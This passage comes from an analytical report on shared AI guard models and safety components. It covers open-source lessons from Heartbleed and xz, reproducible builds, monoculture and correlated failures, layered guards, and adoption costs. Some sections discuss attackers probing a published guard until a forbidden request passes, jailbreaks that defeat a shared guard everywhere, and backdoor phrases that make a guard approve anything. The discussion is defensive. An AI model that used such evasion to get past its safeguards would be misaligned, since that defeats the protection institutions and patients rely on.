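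The two guards reached the same verdict 90% of the time. Tools changed the supporting evidence more often than the verdict, though in one case a search exposed a factual error and lowered a pass to borderline. Tool use depended heavily on the model inside the guard. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 4.1 tool calls per run and GPT-5 Nano averaged 0.2, so a guard with access to search may not use it.

Participants picked their own cases, and the 90% figure measures agreement, not accuracy, so it is too early to conclude whether tools make guards much better. Search also makes a test harder to repeat, since web pages can change between runs. An auditor would need a saved copy of whatever the guard read.

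### Does openness lead to inspection?

Publishing a component lets people look for faults but doesn't give anyone the time to look. Two well-known security failures in open-source software show how much that time matters.

OpenSSL is a library that encrypts much of the traffic between websites and their visitors. At the end of 2011, a volunteer added a feature containing a fault later named Heartbleed. The feature let a visitor send a short message and ask the server to repeat it. The server didn't check the stated length, so a visitor could send one word, claim it was 64,000 characters long, and receive whatever came next in the server's memory, including passwords. Another developer had reviewed the code and missed the fault.

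The faulty version of OpenSSL was public from March 2012 until April 2014, when Neel Mehta of Google and a team at the Finnish security firm Codenomicon independently found the fault. Mehta was reading the code line by line, and Codenomicon was improving a testing tool. The monitoring firm Netcraft estimated that the fault affected around half a million websites by then. OpenSSL was receiving about $2,000 a year in donations and had one full-time developer. Within weeks of the disclosure, large technology companies pledged several million dollars to a new Linux Foundation fund, which paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers. The OpenSSF later took over this kind of work.

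Lasse Collin maintained xz, a widely used compression tool, largely alone and without pay. From 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent him useful improvements, while other accounts, probably fake, complained that he was too slow and pressed him to share the work. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and in February 2024 released a version with a backdoor that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on other people's servers.

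The backdoor lasted five weeks. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than expected, and traced the delay to xz. Few stable systems had installed the release by then. Collin removed the backdoor and published a clean version in May. The OpenSSF and another foundation warned other projects about similar takeovers, but the warning didn't provide more people to help maintainers who work alone.

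Openness helped in both cases, because Mehta could read the code and Freund could trace his suspicion to its source. But it did not lead people to inspect the code early. OpenSSL's staffing changed only after the damage was done, and one person caught the xz backdoor because he was curious about a half-second delay.

People may be less likely to find a guard model's flaws by this kind of luck. When the model wrongly blocks a nurse's question, nothing crashes or slows down, and the error is visible only to the nurse, who may be too busy to report it. Researchers do study guard models. Within a year of gpt-oss-safeguard's release, Zhang and colleagues had shown how badly it handled policies with exceptions. But researchers tend to test what makes a good paper, and few would choose a version that one hospital had retrained on its own examples.

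### Rebuilding a component from its sources

Inspecting source code is useful only if it is the source of the program that people run. A *reproducible build* lets outsiders check this, because anyone who starts from the same source and tools gets a file that is identical to the last bit. If a hospital's copy has a different hash from one that an independent group built, something has changed along the way. The Debian and NixOS projects, which develop versions of Linux, have worked on reproducible builds for years.

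Reproducible builds would not have caught the xz backdoor automatically. Jia Tan had put the script that activated it in the packaged release but not in the public code repository. Two people who built from the package would have got the same infected file. They would have seen a difference only if they had also built from the repository.

For trained models, even the basic check is difficult. A developer can record and replay the random choices made during training, but the hardware also introduces variations. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in a different order can change the last digit of the result. A graphics chip may change the order from run to run, and the differences can grow over billions of steps. Hatta cites a team that nonetheless reproduced seven models exactly, but exact results usually don't carry over to another type of chip or a new software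 version.

A finished model can also answer the same question differently depending on how many other requests the server is processing, even on settings that should always give the same answer. Hatta describes a fix by the company Thinking Machines Lab that gave identical output in 1,000 runs but reduced the server's capacity by about 61.5%. A later version reduced it by about 34%. A hospital that has to explain months later why a question was blocked may find that loss acceptable.

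Few adopters will retrain a guard model themselves, so Hatta proposes that a body such as MLCommons do it for them and publish the hashes. Small models would be the place to start, because many guard models are small enough to retrain on an ordinary research budget.

Hatta also argues that checking the procedure is the only possible audit of a model too large to read. That seems too strong, because a rebuild shows where a model came from, not whether it works well. If the labellers marked opioid questions as drug misuse, a perfect rebuild would block the palliative-care nurse too. A rebuild is most useful against faults that tests are bad at finding, such as a secret phrase that makes a guard approve anything. Ten thousand ordinary questions can't rule out such a phrase, but if the weights match a rebuild from published data, an investigator can at least search the data for it.

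### When publication helps people evade a safeguard

The main objection to publishing a safeguard is that it helps the people the safeguard is meant to stop. Someone with a copy of a guard model can try versions of a forbidden request in private until one gets through. On a hosted service, the provider might notice the attempts and close the account. People who run a published safeguard themselves can also weaken it or switch it off.

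In 1883, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy knows how it works, so that only the key has to be secret. Keeping a design secret also prevents people who would report its faults from examining it, while determined attackers find the faults by trial and error. Researchers who discover a fault usually tell the maintainer privately and publish after a repair or a deadline, often 90 days.

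Publishing works less well for guard models than for ciphers, because a guard has no key that its steward can change after a leak. Retraining the guard takes longer than correcting a line of code, may open new gaps, and doesn't help an adopter who runs an old copy. The worry that people will remove a guard seems weaker, since anyone who runs their own chatbot can already leave out the filter, and doing so takes no protection away from the hospital's patients.

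The balance also depends on what the steward publishes. Error rates for each language could help adopters a great deal and would give attackers little. A list of attack phrases that currently work would help attackers much more than adopters. Several arrangements lie between full publication and secrecy.

A steward can publish the policy and keep the list private, as organisations do with hashes of child abuse images. This works when the policy largely determines what belongs on the list. It is less reassuring for GIFCT's database, because deciding what counts as "glorifying" terrorism takes a lot of judgment.

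Delayed release works well for models and tests. A steward could publish each version of a guard a year after replacing it, or each set of test questions once a new set is in use. Researchers could then see how the rules had changed. Attackers would also benefit, since weaknesses often carry over from one version to the next.

The steward could also give vetted auditors confidential access to weights, labels and logs, on condition that they publish their findings. Where no law requires an audit, the steward decides who gets access. An auditor whom the steward chooses, pays and can prevent from publishing gives outsiders little assurance. It would be better if adopters or a public body chose the auditor, and if the steward could ask the auditor to remove only details that would help an attacker.

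Such an audit could be small. GIFCT's database represents about 408,000 items. If an auditor examined 1,000 of them at random and found that 20 did not meet the published criteria, the true error rate would probably be between 1% and 3%, or roughly 4,000 to 12,000 items across the database. At five minutes per item, the work would take about 83 hours, and nobody would have to publish the films. The auditor would need to see them, though, and some of the companies that added the hashes may already have deleted the films.

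## Is one shared component riskier than many different ones?

A shared component can fail on the same day in every hospital that runs it, even if outsiders have audited it for errors and a good charter stops any one company from exploiting it. *Monoculture* means that many institutions make the same kind of decision with the same system, or with systems that share important parts. The word comes from farming, where one disease can destroy the harvest of a region that grows a single crop.

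Most of the theory concerns hiring and lending, and only some of it carries over to filters for chatbots.

### When a more accurate ranking gives worse results

Replacing each institution's own system with a more accurate shared one doesn't always improve overall results, even when nothing unusual happens. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows this with a model in which two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value that is the same for both firms, but neither firm can see it. A firm can rank the candidates itself or use a vendor's ranking. The firms' own rankings are equally accurate, and their errors are independent. The vendor's ranking is more accurate, but both firms would get the same one. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

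The result rests on two conditions:

- When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate in either one is still better, on average, than the runner-up in that ranking.
- The firm that hires second does better if the firm that hired first used a less accurate ranking, because a good candidate is more likely to be left.

Under these conditions, no matter how accurate the firms' own rankings are, there is some more accurate shared ranking that each firm would choose regardless of what the other did. Yet both firms would do better if neither used it.

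Suppose three candidates are worth 1, 0.5 and 0. In the Mallows model, one of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, each pair of candidates that a ranking puts in the wrong order divides that ranking's probability by a fixed number. Suppose this number is 2 for the firms' own rankings and 2.15 for the vendor's. A firm's own ranking then puts the best candidate first 57.1% of the time, compared with 59.5% for the vendor's. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

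| | Other firm uses its own ranking | Other firm uses the vendor's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 0.621 | 0.615 |
| Firm uses the vendor's ranking | 0.636 | 0.617 |

The vendor's ranking is the better choice in both columns, so both firms use it and get 0.617 each instead of 0.621. When the firms rank separately, the second may notice a good candidate whom the first overlooked. If they share a ranking that puts the best candidate last, she gets neither job. Sharing raises the chance that she gets neither from 11.6% to 12.9%.

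The loss in this example is under 1%, and it disappears if the vendor's ranking is much better. With 3 in place of 2.15, the vendor puts the best candidate first 69% of the time and the average hire is worth 0.654. The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples are also small, about 4% in one case and a drop from 0.552 to 0.551 in another with three firms. Under another standard model of ranking errors, sharing does no harm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) studies a closely related model and finds that the damage is limited, a result it calls "rather reassuring".

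The theorem also depends on scarcity, because once one firm hires a candidate, the other can't. But if one hospital's filter allows a question about morphine, every other hospital's filter can allow it too. So the theorem doesn't show that hospitals would do worse by sharing a better filter. The value of a second check that misses different things does carry over to filters.

### Counting the people whom everyone refuses

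Kleinberg and Raghavan measure the harm to firms. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, look at the people being judged. They define *outcome homogenisation* as the same people getting a bad outcome from every institution they deal with, and they measure it with a ratio:

share of people whom all the systems fail ÷ product of the systems' separate failure rates

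The denominator is the share that all the systems would fail if their errors were independent. A ratio of 1 means shared failures are as common as expected by chance, and a higher ratio means they are more common.

Suppose patients ask a hospital's chatbot and a pharmacy's chatbot the same legitimate question, and each chatbot's filter wrongly refuses 5% of them. If the errors are independent, 0.25% of patients (0.05 × 0.05) are refused by both. If both institutions run the same guard model with the same settings, the same 5% are refused by both, which is 20 times as many.

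If ten institutions share one guard, 5% of people still get no answer anywhere. With ten independent guards, that would happen to about one person in ten trillion. The average number of wrongful refusals per person is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 in both cases, but sharing concentrates them on fewer people. With the shared guard, 5% of people are refused ten times and the rest are never refused. With independent guards, about 40% are refused at least once, but only one in a thousand is refused four times or more.

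Independent guards are clearly better for someone who can ask elsewhere, because she can try another assistant when one refuses, whereas a shared guard could make all ten refuse. The palliative-care nurse can use only her hospital's assistant, so she gains nothing from the pharmacy having a different filter.

The ratio can be misleading on its own because it can rise as the systems become more accurate. Two identical filters that wrongly refuse 1% of people have a ratio of 100, although they shut out far fewer people than the pair with a ratio of 20. An auditor should also report the percentage of people shut out.

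Bommasani and colleagues tested whether sharing training data raises the ratio. In one experiment, they used US census records to train three models to predict whether a person had a job, their income relative to the poverty line, and whether they had health insurance. In some runs the models trained on the same people's records, and in others on separate samples. Sharing records generally led the models to fail the same people more often, though not in every test. Average error rates hardly differed, so accuracy figures alone would not have revealed the problem. The effect was also stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that compares only groups could miss it.

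Their results for sharing a large pre-trained model were mixed. In tests on photographs, models trained from scratch failed together more often than models adapted from a shared one, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Many guard models are adapted from general language models. Two guards adapted from the same model may fail together, but their shared origin doesn't prove that they do.

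### The case in defence of monoculture

Raghavan has since co-written a defence of monoculture, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), which examines the objections in turn and concludes that most are weaker than critics suppose.

#### Exclusion

The most common objection to a shared algorithm is that it shuts the same people out everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan answer that if there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people go without a job however the firms rank them. A candidate turned down by one firm can still be hired by another, since the runner-up at the first firm may be the top remaining candidate at the next. With three candidates, two jobs and random rankings, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of being left out, whether or not the firms share a ranking.

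Critics also argue that one algorithm is more likely to be biased against a group than 90 algorithms are to share the same bias. Hedden and Raghavan reply that people can lose out without any algorithm ranking them last. A candidate whom every firm ranks second gets no job if each firm has a different favourite. Which arrangement is riskier for a group depends on the assumptions made about the algorithms, and Hedden and Raghavan see no obvious reason to prefer one set of assumptions. They add that discrimination may be easier to trace when everyone uses one algorithm.

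They also doubt that monoculture would leave the same people jobless year after year. A decent algorithm would take new qualifications and recent work into account, and any change in who is at the bottom of a shared ranking changes who goes without a job.

The reply about numbers seems right for jobs, but it fails for filters. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that it assumes a fixed number of opportunities. Every film festival could give its acting prize to the same person, so a shared ranking of actors probably would exclude more people. Hedden and Raghavan also concede that if firms hired everyone above a fixed score, a shared algorithm would leave more people jobless. They set that case aside because it implies that the number of jobs depends on how firms rank people. But a guard model does use a fixed threshold. The hospital's filter allows every question that scores below it, and blocking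 one nurse's question doesn't free a place for another's.

Hedden and Raghavan expect competition among prizes to reduce the problem, because nobody would watch a second awards ceremony with the same winners. Hospitals have much less reason to compete over which questions their chatbots answer.

#### Agency

With a single evaluator, people might have no way to improve their chances by trying again elsewhere. Hedden and Raghavan point out that repeated attempts favour people with the time and money to make them. The opposite worry is that a single algorithm gives everybody the same target to game. Hedden and Raghavan suggest averaging the scores of several algorithms, so that tricking one of them gains little.

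Gaming is a bigger problem for safety components than for hiring. A jailbreak that gets past a shared guard works at every institution that runs it, and an attacker can practise on the one that monitors least closely. Averaging the outputs of several guards helps only if the same jailbreak doesn't work on most of them.

#### Information

Hedden and Raghavan accept that many separate judgments contain more information than one. In their simulation of firms hiring from 1,000 candidates, firms with independent estimates hired better people than firms that shared one estimate of the same quality. A shared ranking that averaged all the separate estimates did best, but somebody would have to pay for every estimate.

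They call the objection about exploration "perhaps the most compelling". If every firm follows the same ranking, a candidate it underrates may never get the chance to prove it wrong. In their simulations, separate groups that learned only from their own experience were collectively more likely to discover the better of two options. In practice, large platforms deliberately try some options they rate lower, and firms can't all hire the same person, so some have to go further down the list.

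Nothing forces organizations to experiment with their filters in that way. If all ten hospitals in a region block questions about opioid doses, none of them learns whether answering would have done any harm. If three allowed the questions and kept records, the other seven could look at the results.

### Do guard models fail together?

Replacing one guard with five from different companies helps only if the five make different mistakes, which their accuracy scores can't show.

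There is little direct evidence on this question. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) examines a stack of seven safeguards around one language model, including a guard model and two small classifiers that read the language model's internal activity. The shared language model might make the safeguards fail together, but the paper leaves this as an open empirical question. Apparent shared failures could also come from requests that are hard for any safeguard, or from how the benchmark was built and graded.

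*TRACE* (2026) tested 18 guard models and found that one kind of disguised request sharply weakened even strong guards from different developers, which gives some reason for concern that different guards fail together. However, *GLiGuard* (2026) reports a hand check of a sample of errors, which attributed a substantial share to ambiguous or arguably wrong benchmark labels. When a label is wrong, several good guards will seem to fail on the same item, so a simple count exaggerates how often they fail together.

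The rest of the evidence comes from AI models doing other work:

- Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means in perfect step. Spiro cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. The models were fairly old, and they may have seen some of the answers in training, though removing the suspect questions made little difference.
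- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model knew the answer to 98.4% of the questions, but models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong option.
- *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a repeat of a classic experiment by Knight and Leveson on whether separately written programs fail separately. AI coding agents wrote 48 versions of the same program, and many of the failures coincided.

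*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) has more encouraging results. It collected 41,944 responses from seven open-weight models, which implies about 6,000 prompts. Only 8.5% of the prompts (roughly 500) drew a harmful answer from any model, and only 3.5% of those (about 18) drew one from all seven. So when one model gave a harmful answer, at least one other nearly always answered safely.

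Bommasani and colleagues' ratio makes the same result look alarming. No model can have failed on more than 8.5% of the prompts, so if the failures were independent, all seven models would fail on fewer than one prompt in 30 million. The actual share of prompts on which all seven failed is at least 90,000 times as high.

#### How the baseline changes the answer

This happens partly because some prompts are harder than others. Suppose two guards each miss 1% of easy harmful requests and 19% of hard ones, and that half the requests are easy and half are hard. Each guard misses 10% overall, so multiplying their miss rates suggests that 1% of requests will get past both. The correct figure is 1.81%, even if the guards' errors are independent within each kind of request.

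How much excess agreement researchers find between language models can depend heavily on what they control for. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed two large sets of answers to multiple-choice questions, one from 72 models and the other from 451. Earlier methods, which controlled only for each model's overall ability, had found strong excess agreement. When the reanalysis also controlled for the difficulty of each question, most of the excess disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

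The result also depends on which models are compared. When Jo and colleagues looked only at OpenAI's models, they found almost no excess agreement, because questions that all of these models got wrong looked hard in general. Adding models from other companies showed that some of those questions were hard mainly for OpenAI's models. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any amount of agreement. They recommend that evaluators justify their baseline and their choice of models before measuring, then check whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable choices.

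For a hospital, how often all its guards miss the same request matters more than how far that rate exceeds any baseline, because a miss can harm a patient whether the guards share a flaw or the request was just hard. The cause matters when the hospital decides what to buy. A guard from another developer may catch requests that the present guards miss because of a shared flaw, but it probably won't help much with requests that are hard for every guard.

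### Adding a second or third guard

Using several layers of protection is a common safety strategy. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which stacked safeguards reduce the chance of failure to one in ten billion, provided they fail independently.

The table compares designs for the service described earlier, which handles 1,000,000 requests, 1,000 of them harmful. Each guard misses 10% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. "In series" means every guard checks every request and any one can block it. The last two columns assume that half of each guard's errors are shared by all the guards and the other half are independent.

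| Design | Harmful requests missed (independent errors) | Harmless requests blocked (independent errors) | Harmful requests missed (half shared) | Harmless requests blocked (half shared) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One guard | 100 | 9,990 | 100 | 9,990 |
| Two in series | 10 | 19,880 | 53 | 14,960 |
| Three in series | 1 | 29,671 | 50 | 19,905 |
| Three with a majority vote | 28 | 298 | 58 | 5,070 |

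If two guards each miss 10% of harmful requests and their errors are independent, both will miss only 1%. But using them in series blocks a harmless request if either guard flags it. A majority vote among three guards reduces both kinds of error, because at least two have to make the same mistake.

Shared errors remove most of these gains. In the last two columns, 50 harmful requests get past every guard, so adding guards cannot bring the misses below 50. A third guard in series catches about three more harmful requests and blocks nearly 5,000 more harmless ones. The vote still roughly halves the wrongful blocks, but it takes three times as much computation. Running the same guard three times, with the same settings and no randomness, would give the same results as the first row.

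Real guards can have much higher error rates on difficult tests. In *TRACE*, the guard model PolyGuard-8B (not the similarly named benchmark by Kang and colleagues) had one of the better balances on prompts, missing 9.58% of unsafe ones and wrongly blocking 9.11% of safe ones. Two independent guards in series, each with those rates, would miss 0.9% of unsafe prompts but wrongly block 17.4% of safe ones, which few hospitals would tolerate. A majority vote among three such guards would reduce both rates to about 2.5%.

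*An Inline Control Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) describes a transport system that combined two designs. A safety classifier screened messages first, and then a panel of AI judges voted. The combination reduced false alarms while still catching most attacks. But this was only one application, and in the Colombian vote a panel did worse than its best member.

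The design also affects who has control. If the hospital runs three vendors' guards in series, each vendor can block the nurse's question by tightening its own threshold. With a majority vote, the other two can overrule it. A vote therefore protects the hospital from a change by any single vendor, even if it catches few extra attacks.

#### Making the errors more independent

Developers can try to build guards that fail on different requests. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) study how to train several models so that they are rarely all wrong about the same case. They distinguish errors caused by the training data from errors caused by random choices during training.

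Retraining on the same data won't fix a fault in the data. Suppose one example in 1,000 comes from palliative care. A training set of 1,000 randomly chosen examples has a 37% chance of containing none. Ten guards trained on a set with none would have no evidence that palliative care questions are legitimate, and all ten might block them. With 5,000 examples, the chance of having none falls to 0.7%. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, this need for extra data is unavoidable. They warn that running many models gives "false security" unless independent data support them.

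Separate training sets are the simplest remedy. If three guards learn from independent data and each has a 5% chance of being wrong about a given question, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.0125%. Hospitals could get closer to this by having different groups of clinicians label different patients' questions, though clinicians with the same training may still make some of the same mistakes.

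If the errors come from random choices in training, retraining on the same data can help. Cohen and colleagues show that this works reliably when the training method is *replicable*, meaning that when its random choices are fixed, it produces models that give nearly the same verdicts whichever sample they learn from. But replicable methods can need far more data, and the researchers consider separate training sets more practical in most cases. Their proofs cover simple yes-or-no classifiers. They don't cover models that share a pre-trained parent, as many guards do, which the researchers leave for future work.

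### Shared weaknesses and shared repairs

A shared guard exposes every adopter to the same weakness, but one repair can protect them all. Suppose ten hospitals share a guard, someone finds a jailbreak, and a well-funded team repairs it in three days. The hospitals are exposed for a total of 30 hospital-days. If each hospital had its own guard with one such weakness, and each repair also took three days, the total would still be 30. If the smaller teams behind the separate guards needed 15 days each, the total would be 150.

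Sharing can therefore reduce total exposure while making the worst day much worse. If ten hospitals' chatbots fail at different times over a year, the hospitals can help each other, for instance by sending urgent questions to a neighbour whose chatbot still works, but they can't do this if all ten fail together. A component with more users also attracts more attackers and more people who look for faults to repair.

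The repair reaches only the hospitals that install it, but a hospital that accepts every update automatically also gets the steward's mistakes. A staged release is a reasonable compromise. The steward could first send an update to one hospital in ten and compare what gets blocked there before and after. If the threshold had dropped from 0.8 to 0.6, the blocked morphine questions would show up at one hospital instead of ten. An urgent repair would need to go out faster, and the adopters should agree in advance on what counts as urgent.

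Hospitals could also share the guard's code and weights but write their own policies. Suppose that 6,000 of the 9,990 wrongful blocks come from a rule against discussing drug doses, which makes sense for a school but not for a hospital. If the hospital rewrites the rule and the guard follows the new version, 3,990 wrongful blocks remain, fewer than the 5,070 from a majority vote with half-shared errors, and the hospital needs only one guard. Mistakes in one hospital's policy also affect only that hospital.

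The 100 misses remain, and a carelessly written exception could add to them. Some guards also keep applying rules that the adopter has deleted, so the gain could be smaller. A jailbreak that confuses the model will work at all ten hospitals, regardless of their policies. For the most dangerous actions, a different kind of component may help more than another guard model. A rule engine that holds every change to a morphine prescription until a pharmacist approves it doesn't interpret language, so clever wording that gets past the guard won't affect it.

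## What leads institutions to adopt shared components, and what stops them?

A rule that holds morphine prescriptions for a pharmacist helps only a hospital that can afford to install the rule engine and keep it running. In *The Future of Platform Power* (2021), the legal scholar Daphne Keller named four practical problems that middleware for social media had to solve: whether outsiders could process huge amounts of platform data remotely, how everyone would get paid, who would bear the cost of curating content, and how to protect the data of users' friends. These problems look rather different when the adopter is a hospital, a bank, a ministry or an AI company.

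### Keller's four problems outside social media

Adopting a shared component is more feasible for a hospital than for a feed provider, because the hospital checks only its own conversations. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* tested three open-weight models that each fit on one consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory. Judged against human moderators, they caught 81–97% of rule-breaking posts and passed 91–100% of harmless ones. Four proprietary models caught 72–98% and passed 93–99%. The posts were short, in English and without pictures, and the results exclude cases where an open-weight model reasoned for so long that it hit the length limit.

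Connecting a component to an institution's other systems can be harder than running it. In June 2026, a Bluesky employee installed Coop, ROOST's console for human moderators, and found no ready-made way to feed messages into it. ROOST's head of product agreed in Off Protocol's *Policy Without Tools Is Just Poetry* that this piece was missing. A bank with dozens of old systems would have to build many such connections. A ministry that buys a complete chatbot may not be able to build any, because the supplier decides where a filter can go. An AI company has the engineers to build them, but its traffic is closest to the scale Keller worried about.

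Payment is less of an obstacle for institutions than for social media users, who expect not to pay. Hospitals, banks and ministries regularly buy software, but they are less used to paying for something they can download for free, and each can hope that the others will fund its upkeep.

Sharing software doesn't remove the cost of curation. Kyodo, a chat app that runs Coop, reviewed about 5,600 cases in one week with six reviewers, according to ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* (2026). At one minute per case, that is 93 hours of work. At an assumed $15 an hour, reviewing at that rate would cost about $6,100 a month, 23 times the $260 that Kyodo pays to run the software. A bank could give this work to its existing compliance staff, but a hospital would have to take clinicians away from patients or leave disputed cases unread.

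Privacy is probably harder to protect for these adopters than for social media companies. A woman who asks a hospital's chatbot about her husband's morphine reveals his illness without his consent. If a vendor hosts the filter, the vendor receives that message too. Running the filter in-house prevents this only if every part runs there. ROOST writes that all of Kyodo's safety data stays within Kyodo's systems, but the diagram in the same case study shows Coop checking content with OpenAI's moderation service.

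### What adoption has looked like

Bluesky, where anyone can build a feed for others to use, is the largest trial of middleware so far. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* draws on interviews with 24 feed creators and two developers of feed-building tools, and on an analysis of 88,302 feeds. It counts likes as subscriptions because Bluesky doesn't reveal who follows a feed. About 44% of the feeds had no subscribers. Among the rest, the median was three, and only 121 feeds had more than 1,000.

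Bluesky's feed system is open to anyone, but most creators depend on a few tools. Only three of the 24 creators had built their own infrastructure, and one tool, SkyFeed, hosted 85% of all feeds in 2024. Some creators without technical training didn't fully understand their working filters, so they changed the settings as little as possible.

Most of the people who maintain these feeds and tools are unpaid. One developer, whose tool hosts thousands of feeds, had about 150 sponsors and once received a $1,000 grant from Bluesky. Donations covered most of the server costs until use surged around the US elections. The creator of one of the largest news feeds estimated earning $2,000–3,000 from advertising in a year and gave about half of it to related projects. The researchers recruited mainly on Bluesky and didn't interview subscribers, so they probably missed many people who had given up. A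 hospital's filter might well include code that a hobbyist maintains, even though the hospital wouldn't rely on hobbyists to run it.

Bluesky itself, a better-funded adopter, uses Osprey, a rule engine that Discord built and donated to ROOST. Bluesky's analysts used to need a programmer to change a rule, but now they write rules themselves. ROOST (2026) reports that they add 22 rules a month, up from 13. Each day, Osprey processes over 45 million events and takes more than 100,000 actions. ROOST estimates that Bluesky saves about $70,000 a year on data storage, roughly 70% of the old cost.

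These figures describe speed and cost, but the case study gives no error rate for the 100,000 daily actions. One of the rules labels a new account a spammer if it comes from a "high-risk" country and links to a known spam domain. Other rules can reuse the same list of countries, so whoever edits the list may change several rules at once.

Kyodo replaced its own system with Coop. ROOST says Coop costs 60% less than the alternatives, which implies that the alternatives would cost about $650 a month. In under two weeks, Kyodo reported 19 cases of suspected child abuse to the US clearing house, NCMEC. ROOST says these would otherwise have gone undetected, but it gives no count from before the change. Kyodo's chief executive says the company previously had to file every report by hand, so at least some of the gain came from easier paperwork.

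#### Who is doing the counting

Nearly all of these accounts are success stories that ROOST chose to tell. Some of the early adopters were also partners that had agreed to use ROOST's tools and contribute code, according to Platformer's report at the launch. *Coop 1.0*, published by ROOST, reports the most impressive saving, a 95% cut in annual safety costs, but doesn't name the adopter.

The developer guide for atproto, the protocol behind Bluesky, lists Osprey as one of two services in its moderation system, which partly confirms from the adopter's side that Bluesky uses Osprey. It is less clear whether Matrix, a network for encrypted chat, uses it. In early 2026, ROOST presented Matrix as an Osprey user, while the foundation behind Matrix still listed Osprey among tools to explore.

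There doesn't seem to be an independent count of adopters, and one would be hard to make. ROOST's *Coop is now a Digital Public Good* (2026) acknowledges that some organisations run Coop without telling anyone. A steward that doesn't know who its users are has little power over them, but it also can't warn them about a fault or show a funder how many people depend on its work.

### Reasons to adopt, and reasons to hold back

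Small institutions adopt shared components mainly because of cost. François (2025) reports in *ROOST in Review* that safety teams kept describing themselves as overloaded and said that policy was moving faster than tools. New legal duties add to the pressure. In the Off Protocol interview, Bluesky's Alex Garnett argued that large networks expect a grace period when a new rule arrives, while smaller ones have to comply at once.

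A second attraction is having a defence if something goes wrong. A hospital whose chatbot harms a patient could argue in court that it used the same filter as every other hospital. In the US, that argument may not be enough. In 1932, a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios and missed the weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios then, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Courts have traditionally deferred more to common practice in medicine, so a shared filter might protect a hospital better than it would protect a bank.

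This defence can also discourage improvement. If a patient is harmed, a hospital that replaced the usual filter with a better one has to explain why it did so, while a hospital that kept a mediocre filter can point out that everyone else uses it too.

A leading AI developer has much less to gain from adopting a shared component. It already has a filter that fits its own models, and it can learn from its own traffic. It may also use safety as a selling point. Discord could more easily give Osprey away because its product is chat. A Discord director said in ROOST's 2025 announcement that safety tools shouldn't be a competitive advantage. Leading developers are more willing to give components to others, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-safeguard, than to replace their own. Some also stay out of shared projects because of the projects' aims, as Google, Anthropic and OpenAI did when the Open Secure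 AI Alliance launched.

An institution may adopt a component for show. It could install a guard model, set the threshold so high that the model blocks almost nothing, and still announce that it uses a respected safety tool. Joining a shared program is also easier than using it, and many of GIFCT's members have never connected to its database. A buyer or regulator could check for this by asking how many messages the component blocked last month and who reviewed them.

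### Why the free service usually wins

Perspective spread largely because it was free and easy to call, and the same advantages favour its successors. Kyodo's costs show how strong these incentives are. The table compares the cost of using Coop alongside OpenAI's free moderation service, which Kyodo uses now, with the cost of using Coop alongside a guard model that Kyodo would run itself. The first two prices come from ROOST and OpenAI. The other two are assumptions: $0.50 an hour to rent a suitable graphics card, and five hours of an engineer's time each month at $80 an hour.

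| Monthly cost | Coop with OpenAI's free service | Coop with a self-hosted guard |
|---|---|---|
| Running Coop | $260 | $260 |
| Fee for the moderation service | $0 | None |
| Graphics card, day and night | None | $365 |
| Extra engineering time | None | $400 |
| Total | $260 | $1,025 |

Running its own guard would cost Kyodo $765 a month more than using the free service, or $9,180 a year. One card could easily handle the 800 cases reviewed each day. But Kyodo's total grew from over 150 million messages in June to over 700 million in November, which suggests around 40 messages a second. Checking every message would probably take more cards, so the free service would save Kyodo even more.

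The free service is the sensible choice for a small company in any given month. But over time, Kyodo's reviewers would get used to OpenAI's categories, and Kyodo's rules would depend on OpenAI's scores. If OpenAI started charging, it could ask for up to $765 a month before a self-hosted guard became cheaper, and somewhat more because switching takes work. If OpenAI closed the service, Kyodo would have to find the money and redo its thresholds at short notice. It could at least keep Coop, with its queues and records, whereas Perspective's users could not keep Perspective.

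Access to some free services is also restricted. OpenAI offers a new classifier for child abuse images through Coop at no charge, but organisations must apply and be approved. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that applicants need a way to review flagged images and report them. That is a reasonable condition for such material. Still, OpenAI decides who gets the classifier, even though anyone can run the Coop console.

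The console, Coop, is also being offered as a hosted service again. It began as Cove, which a start-up hosted for its customers, and ROOST spent months rebuilding it so that adopters could run it themselves. According to Discord's *How ROOST Is Advancing Online Safety*, Musubi has since announced a hosted version based on Coop. Musubi's customers would rely on it for updates and uptime, but could switch to their own copy of Coop if they could take their records with them. They would be much less dependent than customers of a service whose code nobody else has.

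Ten small platforms could also share one self-hosted guard. If one card could handle all their traffic, each would pay about $77 a month instead of $765. But someone would have to run the machine, and the other nine would depend on whoever did.

### Who is liable when a shared component fails

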